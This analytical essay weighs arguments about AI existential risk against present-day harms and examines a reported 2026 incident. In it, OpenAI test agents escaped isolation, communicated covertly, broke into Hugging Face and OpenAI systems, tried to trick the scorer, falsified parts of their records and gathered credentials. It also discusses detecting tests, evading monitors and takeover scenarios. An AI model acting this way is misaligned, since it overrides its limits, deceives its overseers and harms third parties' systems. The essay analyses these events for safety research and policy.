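Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the charge of distraction from articles and interviews by critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the editors of Nature. Jordan isn't among them, but his complaints fit the reconstruction well. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
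   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate on policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
   - Companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians write bills about future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Therefore the talk distracts from the harm that AI does today.

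The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present problems.

They agree that investment soared, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made people worry. They say there is no evidence that the worry caused the investment. That seems too strong, given what Altman wrote about the founding of OpenAI. ChatGPT probably explains most of the investment after 2022, but OpenAI, which released it, was founded partly out of fear of AGI.

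They answer the point about executives by noting that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing down the dangers. Rich companies get meetings with presidents whatever the subject. This is a good reply about the cause of the second effect, but the effect itself is easier to see now than when they wrote. Six companies signed a promise at the White House to police themselves, under a title that included "Super Intelligence", which is almost exactly what the critics described.

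Their other examples are also weaker now. As evidence that companies worried about present harms, they noted that Google had withdrawn an image generator that made historically inaccurate pictures. As evidence that politicians worried about them too, they cited Newsom's decisions in 2024 and an executive order by President Biden that covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and by the end of 2026 members of Congress were demanding a ban on superintelligence. Fear of extinction wasn't Trump's reason for revoking the order, so the revocation isn't evidence of distraction. But the order is no longer evidence that Washington is dealing with present harms.

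Their objection to the second premise has held up better. Attention and money aren't always fixed amounts, and a rule that requires a company to test its models may catch a biased answer as well as a dangerous one. They admit some conflict is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want companies to spend their effort cleaning training data, which might do little about a system that escapes human control.

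Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported". One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the conclusion is a reasonable judgment of what the critics have shown. It does not prove that no distraction occurs. Part of their evidence is that interest in AI ethics, including Google searches and funding for ethics organisations, stayed level or grew while talk of extinction increased. But interest might have grown more without that talk, just as the committee in the opening example increased its hearings from ten to twelve but might otherwise have held fifteen.

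### Worries that help each other

Some writers think the two sets of worries usually reinforce each other. Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another, but recommends assuming that any claim of displacement is false until somebody shows otherwise. This seems too strong as a general rule, since it would excuse people from looking at particular budgets and committees.

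*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the worries by arguing that the harm existing systems do to societies and their politics can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. Suppose a country's hospitals and newspapers have relied for years on software that is often wrong but always sounds certain. When an epidemic arrives, officials may not know which figures to believe, and the public may not believe the officials. On this view, the error bars Jordan calls for would be useful even to someone who cared only about preventing extinction.

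In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) complains, much as Jordan does, that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the danger to economies and democracies. But the scenario he then explores depends on AGI. In it, a few companies come to control most of the world's cognitive work, the rich no longer need everybody else's labour, and democratic institutions break down. He thinks this extreme is unlikely but worth planning for, partly through stronger competition policy. If AGI were left out of the discussion, he would lose his main reason for urgency about a problem that Jordan also cares about.

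Experts don't seem to divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. The group gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The five included dangerous capabilities as well as unemployment and inequality, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

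Checking whether a sepsis alert works in a new hospital requires access to the company's records, a test the company didn't design and the authority to stop the product. Checking whether an AI agent stays within its instructions requires the same three things, so a law that provides them for one could easily cover the other. But inspectors' time is still limited, and if the government hires only one, she can't visit the hospital and the laboratory on the same day.

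## What the argument implies for existential-risk priorities

A foundation that found Jordan persuasive would still have to decide what to do about its grants for preventing extinction. It could draw any of four conclusions:

1. Drop the work, because superintelligence is fiction.
2. Keep the work but give it less weight.
3. Do the reliability engineering first.
4. Treat both as one engineering problem, with the same specialists and rules covering a faulty sepsis alert and an AI agent that escapes its limits.

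Jordan's remarks support different priorities for existential-risk work. He told Cerf that no step in Hinton's argument was credible, which is a reason to drop the work. But he also said that society needs to talk about far-fetched things from time to time, and he objected to such talk becoming dominant. That supports giving it less weight, at least in public. His oldest wish, to turn the field into what AIhub calls a "human-centric engineering discipline", supports doing the engineering first.

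Jordan's praise for Yoshua Bengio's practical work on safety fits better with treating existential risk and infrastructure engineering as one problem. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Jordan didn't mention LawZero, but if he had work like this in mind, he approves of at least some efforts to prevent a catastrophe. He may object mainly to people who talk about the danger without building anything. His statements give the least support to dropping work on existential risk altogether.

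### The dangers Jordan lists himself

In his May 2026 speech at Berkeley, Jordan began with the dangers of AI, though he said the wonders usually come first. He listed lost jobs, fake content, growing inequality of wealth and opportunity, and an education system that needs a complete overhaul. He expects these problems to put the existence of democracy in question, as anti-democratic movements feed on them. He still thinks people need the technology to advance.

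None of the harms Jordan lists requires a superintelligence. But existential risk covers more than extinction, and it might include a government using AI to abolish elections and prevent anyone from ever restoring them. Jordan didn't say that the damage to democracy would be permanent, so his list doesn't commit him to believing in an existential risk, though it brings him closer to that belief than the phrase "science fiction" suggests.

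Jordan also told the graduates to take a deep breath, because the opportunities and challenges will still be there in a year, in five years and in ten. That is good advice about a career and about most of the items on his list, since a country that fails to retrain its programmers this year can try again next year. But it would be bad advice about a danger that might become irreversible in the meantime, so whether it applies to existential risk depends largely on how likely such a danger is.

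### When the ranking changes

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One checks hospital software and will save 100,000 lives. The other cuts the risk of extinction from AI by 1 per cent of its value, so that a risk of 10 per cent, for example, would become 9.9 per cent. If the risk is p, and the government counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the second programme saves on average

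0.01 × p × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 × p

lives. This equals 100,000 when p is 1 in 800, or 0.125 per cent.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Lives the extinction programme saves on average | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.08 | Hospital software |
| 0.1 per cent | 80,000 | Hospital software |
| 0.125 per cent (1 in 800) | 100,000 | Equal |
| 1 per cent | 800,000 | Extinction |
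| 10 per cent | 8 million | Extinction |

Common Dreams reports Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, which is at least 80 times the break-even value. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira gives the AI developer Craig Kaplan's estimate as 10 per cent and lists an earlier debate whose title puts the economist Noah Smith's at 0.1 per cent. A title is weak evidence of what Smith believes, but an estimate of 0.1 per cent would be just below the break-even value and so favour the hospital.

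Jordan can't be placed in the table because he hasn't given a number. Jerry Kaplan (not Craig Kaplan), whose views are close to Jordan's, came nearer to giving one when he told Mounk that he ranked extinction by AI with the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. Most people would put the chance of such a landing well below 1 in 800.

### What is wrong with the sum

Nobody has a record of past worlds with advanced AI from which to estimate p, and Hinton's figure is 100 to 200 times Smith's. Hinton defends giving numbers anyway in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, where he points out that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing and says that the purpose of a number is to convey that the risk is serious. That seems a fair use of a rough guess, but the guess isn't necessarily accurate enough to multiply by 8 billion.

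The 1 per cent cut is just as much of a guess. If the programme cut the risk by only a hundredth of that, the break-even value would rise from 1 in 800 to 1 in 8, and even many worried researchers would choose the hospitals. The programme might also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic policies based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Jerry Kaplan adds in Persuasion that slowing AI could deprive people of tools against pandemics and asteroids. If the programme had a one-in-three chance of raising the risk by 1 per cent instead of lowering it by the same amount, the break-even value would be 1 in 267. If the two outcomes were equally likely, no probability of extinction would justify paying for the programme.

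The break-even value also depends on whether future people count. Including 800 billion people yet to be born would put it near 1 in 80,000. With enough future people, the calculation would favour the extinction programme at almost any probability above zero. Some philosophers accept this, but many others think a method must be flawed if it gives a one-in-a-trillion danger priority over every hospital.

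Jordan told the Berkeley graduates a story about a famous statistician who couldn't decide whether to move from one US coast to the other. A colleague reminded him that he was an expert and only had to consider the possible outcomes and choose the option with the highest expected utility. The statistician replied that his colleague didn't understand, because this was real life.

Jordan's technical work contains a serious alternative to calculations that rely on a probability of extinction. His drug-trial contracts use the rules with the best worst-case outcome, which protects a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants have useless products. The same caution would favour spending something on preventing extinction, because nobody knows how likely it is. Taken too far, worst-case reasoning would have governments preparing for Kaplan's aliens, so it needs some evidence that the danger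 is possible.

The sum can't rank the programmes, but it does show that anyone who uses the label "science fiction" to justify dropping the work must think either that the risk is far below 1 in 800 or that nobody can usefully reduce it. In practice, a government can also fund some of each programme, and the first few million dollars in a neglected field usually achieve more than the next few million in a crowded one.

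### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had set up the tests so that the agents shouldn't be able to use the open internet or communicate with each other. They did both, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own.

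In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and admits to failures in training, safeguards and management. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating by the model. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. The company had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

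Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't realize how serious this was and let the tests resume.

OpenAI also gave access to outside researchers, who describe their six days at its offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In his own summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the forbidden channel and 700 that joined the attack. Judging from the agents’ written reasoning, their most common motive was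 to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

They had no need to. The agents had found a way to get the answers within hours, but mistakenly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI says the attack didn't improve their scores. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent deliberately falsified part of the record of what it was doing. Greenblatt adds that the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, and that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

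The investigators took no payment, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The forbidden communication had begun in May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems went on until 19 July. Their remit also excluded whether the safeguards worked. The best independent evidence about the agents' motives therefore covers one week chosen by the company under investigation.

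### Bad engineering or early loss of control

Jordan told Cerf that the attack was above all "bad engineering practices". He said that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. In his view, OpenAI was running rather stupid experiments that let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. Jerry Kaplan was harsher, telling Mounk that the words "incompetence and negligence" came to mind. The security company Recorded Future also blames management more than the machines in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, though it sells security services to managers.

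OpenAI's own account supports much of this. A company that has a working monitor and doesn't switch it on for its most dangerous tests has an engineering problem, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. But the critics get some details wrong. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents rather than letting them do whatever they wanted. Kaplan called it "completely false" that the agents broke out, but OpenAI reports that they got past its barriers by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

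Engineers sometimes cause explosions on purpose. In 1954, American engineers deliberately destroyed a small nuclear reactor called BORAX-I at a remote site in the Idaho desert to learn how it would fail. Kaplan makes a similar allowance for OpenAI, comparing its decision to switch off the models' safety controls to cutting a car's brake line in a test. OpenAI's mistake was to run the test while the models could reach other people's computers and nobody was watching.

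*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the November lectures of Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take full control. He puts the chance of a takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Hinton said that the incident "used to be the domain of science fiction", and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

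The two things Christiano said were missing make a very large difference, because a minor intrusion and an attempt to seize power may both begin with a security breach. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents also recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

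Still, the attack provides evidence for Hinton's claim, until then mostly theoretical, that a system with goals will seek control. OpenAI found that some agents, for the sake of a test score, stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

Jordan's explanation accounts well for how the agents got out, but less well for why so many of them tried. The failure to contain them was a management problem, but the agents themselves were also a hazard.

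### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy would reliably remove the cause. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

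If bad practice fully explains the behaviour, good practice should eliminate it. OpenAI's first results are encouraging. In these tests, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold.

A hundredfold drop may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose 1 agent in 10 would start an attack without those protections and 1 in 1,000 would with them. Among 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents followed the discoveries of a few, so one agent might be enough to lead many others into an attack.

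Jordan could reply that an engineer would add another layer. A monitor that misses 1 attack in 100 would bring the 70 per cent down to about 1.2 per cent. That calculation assumes the two layers fail independently, as a pump and a valve from different factories usually do. But agents that get past the first layer by hiding what they are doing may well get past the monitor the same way.

Retraining offers a more direct test. Christiano warns that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose a model cheats on 20 per cent of its tasks, and after the developer penalizes it, the rate falls to 1 per cent on tests that resemble the training. If the rate also falls to 1 per cent on hidden tests that the model can't recognize, the problem was an ordinary fault and the developer has fixed it. A rate of 15 per cent on the hidden tests would mean that the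 model had mostly learned when not to cheat, which would make Christiano's reading much more plausible.

More accidents at OpenAI wouldn't settle the matter. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency there, has since resigned. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Because Robinson blames a culture of fixing problems only after they appear, Jordan could count the incident as more bad practice. Christiano could still count it as more evidence that agents are hard to control. Jordan would find it much harder to explain a similar attack at a laboratory that had all its monitors running and a good record of acting on warnings.

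### What both sides would build

Much of the practical work doesn't depend on which reading is right. Web Directions lists a chapter of Jordan's May 2026 podcast called "Safety is a property of the whole system". Carnegie Mellon University's course on machine learning in production teaches the same principle, and according to slides from CMU, software can't be called safe or unsafe on its own. OpenAI achieved the hundredfold drop, for example, by changing only the instructions and software around the model.

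One way to check a whole system is to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator must say what could go wrong and show why its precautions are good enough, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault.

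Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in a 2024 paper. A company might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. OpenAI could hardly have used the first argument in July, because it was testing how good the model was at breaking into computers. It would have had to argue that the agents couldn't reach the internet or each other, and that somebody would notice if they did. Its staff had seen evidence against this in late May, so an honest safety case would have failed about six weeks before the attack.

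Safety cases can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run to gather "more evidence of alignment", which is close to what a safety case requires. It described this plan on 26 August and restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI apparently judged it itself.

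Stuart Russell, a colleague of Jordan's at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, also compares AI with bridges. He often points out that civil engineers have no separate speciality in bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. By the same reasoning, safety should be part of what AI researchers mean by AI. Jordan could agree with all of this, yet Russell is one of the best-known people warning about human extinction from AI.

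Jordan and Russell disagree about whether engineers can make today's models safe. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell calls the training of language models on huge amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and says that adding safety afterwards "just absolutely doesn't work". Jordan thinks engineers can often build a reliable system around a model they don't understand. The hundredfold drop supports Jordan's view, though it falls far short of the standard Russell has in mind. Russell said European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, while engineers at AI companies had told him they put the risk of catastrophe at 60 or 70 per cent.

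Russell concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", which can't be right. Dividing 65 per cent by 1 in 10 million gives 6.5 million, and even a 100 per cent chance of catastrophe would be only 10 million times the limit. He was also comparing an annual limit with what seem to be guesses about the total risk. His point would hold even if the factor were much smaller, since an industry whose engineers guessed 1 in 1,000 would still fall far short of nuclear standards.

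Nobody can watch a nuclear plant for millions of years to check how rarely it fails. Showing by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that something fails less than once in 10 million trials would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Nuclear engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. This works because they know the parts and how they connect, knowledge that Jordan says the field of AI lacks. His complaint about missing foundations is also one of the better arguments for worrying about catastrophe, because nobody can yet show by calculation that the risk from AI is small.

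In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, sets out what engineers can do in the meantime. He starts with traditional safety engineering, in which engineers define the conditions a system will operate in and divide them into scenarios. A system in the open world will meet conditions that nobody listed, so he wants engineers to look for anomalies and near misses and to treat the design as never finished. By that standard, what OpenAI's staff saw in May was a near miss, and somebody should have stopped the tests to study it.

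Narayanan and Kapoor would extend this approach to all of society. Their overall answer to catastrophic risks is *resilience*, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. A hospital that can work on paper for a week, for example, is better off whether a bug, a criminal or an AI agent takes down its computers. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. That suits a government that doesn't know p, because it can fund investigations like METR's before committing to something drastic.

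Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and haven't tried to attach probabilities to it. A median is a poor guide to insurance, since most owners insure their houses even though a house doesn't burn down in the median year. They can reasonably object to a ban that would do great harm if they are right, but a government can't work out from their forecast how much to spend in case they are wrong.

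### Failures that teach nothing

In the history of engineering that Jordan appeals to, people learned largely from collapses and explosions. Robinson wants AI companies to hire safety experts from nuclear power and aviation because those industries learned from disasters that killed thousands. But he also thinks an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown. Hinton warns that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

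Some people in the industry seem to be counting on a smaller disaster coming first. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports that Russell told him about the unnamed head of an AI company who expected governments to do nothing until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered that the best case. The alternative was that governments wouldn't act until something bigger and irreversible happened. When Gilman asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like, Russell suggested a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid or froze its financial system for weeks. The story is secondhand and the executive is anonymous, but his reasoning takes the idea of learning from failure to an ugly conclusion.

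The Hugging Face attack was a lesson that did much less harm. Jordan told Cerf to expect more such episodes. If they get worse gradually and stay visible, engineers will have time to learn from each one, and his approach has a good chance of working.

The critics worry that later failures will be less visible. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell says that agents stealing information have so far behaved as naively as children robbing a bank, but that it is only a matter of time before they can hide their tracks well enough. After that, a year with no detected incidents could mean either that the safeguards were working or that the agents had become better at evading them.

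Engineers can't use ordinary testing to distinguish an agent that reliably behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. But that assumes the tests resemble real use, much as conformal prediction assumes that future cases resemble past ones. An agent that detects tests and behaves differently in them breaks this assumption, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

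Engineers have already dealt with systems that behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads. People wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it. Disguising the tests is still the obvious remedy, but it gets harder as models get better at recognizing them.

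Doing reliability engineering before research on agents that conceal their behaviour would be a mistake. A hospital has no urgent need for that research, because its sepsis alert doesn't conceal anything, so a funder that waited until hospital software was reliable might start the research years too late. It would be better to treat unreliable software and deceptive agents as one engineering problem, provided that "engineering" includes work on systems that undermine their own tests.

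Jordan's work on drug-trial contracts is more relevant to existential risk than his talk of science fiction suggests. The contracts assume that the company being tested knows something it would rather hide, and the mathematics would be the same if the company were an AI agent. But the contracts work because a company with a worthless drug loses its fee, and an AI agent has no money to lose. Penalties in training are the nearest equivalent, but they may teach the agent to hide what it knows more effectively.

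A regulator could make the developer pay instead. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, pointed to civil and criminal liability for rogue agents when he dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "distraction". Liability would probably have made OpenAI's managers more interested in what their staff saw in May. It would do less to prevent a disaster that bankrupted the developer, because a company can't lose more than it has, and it would do nothing to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.
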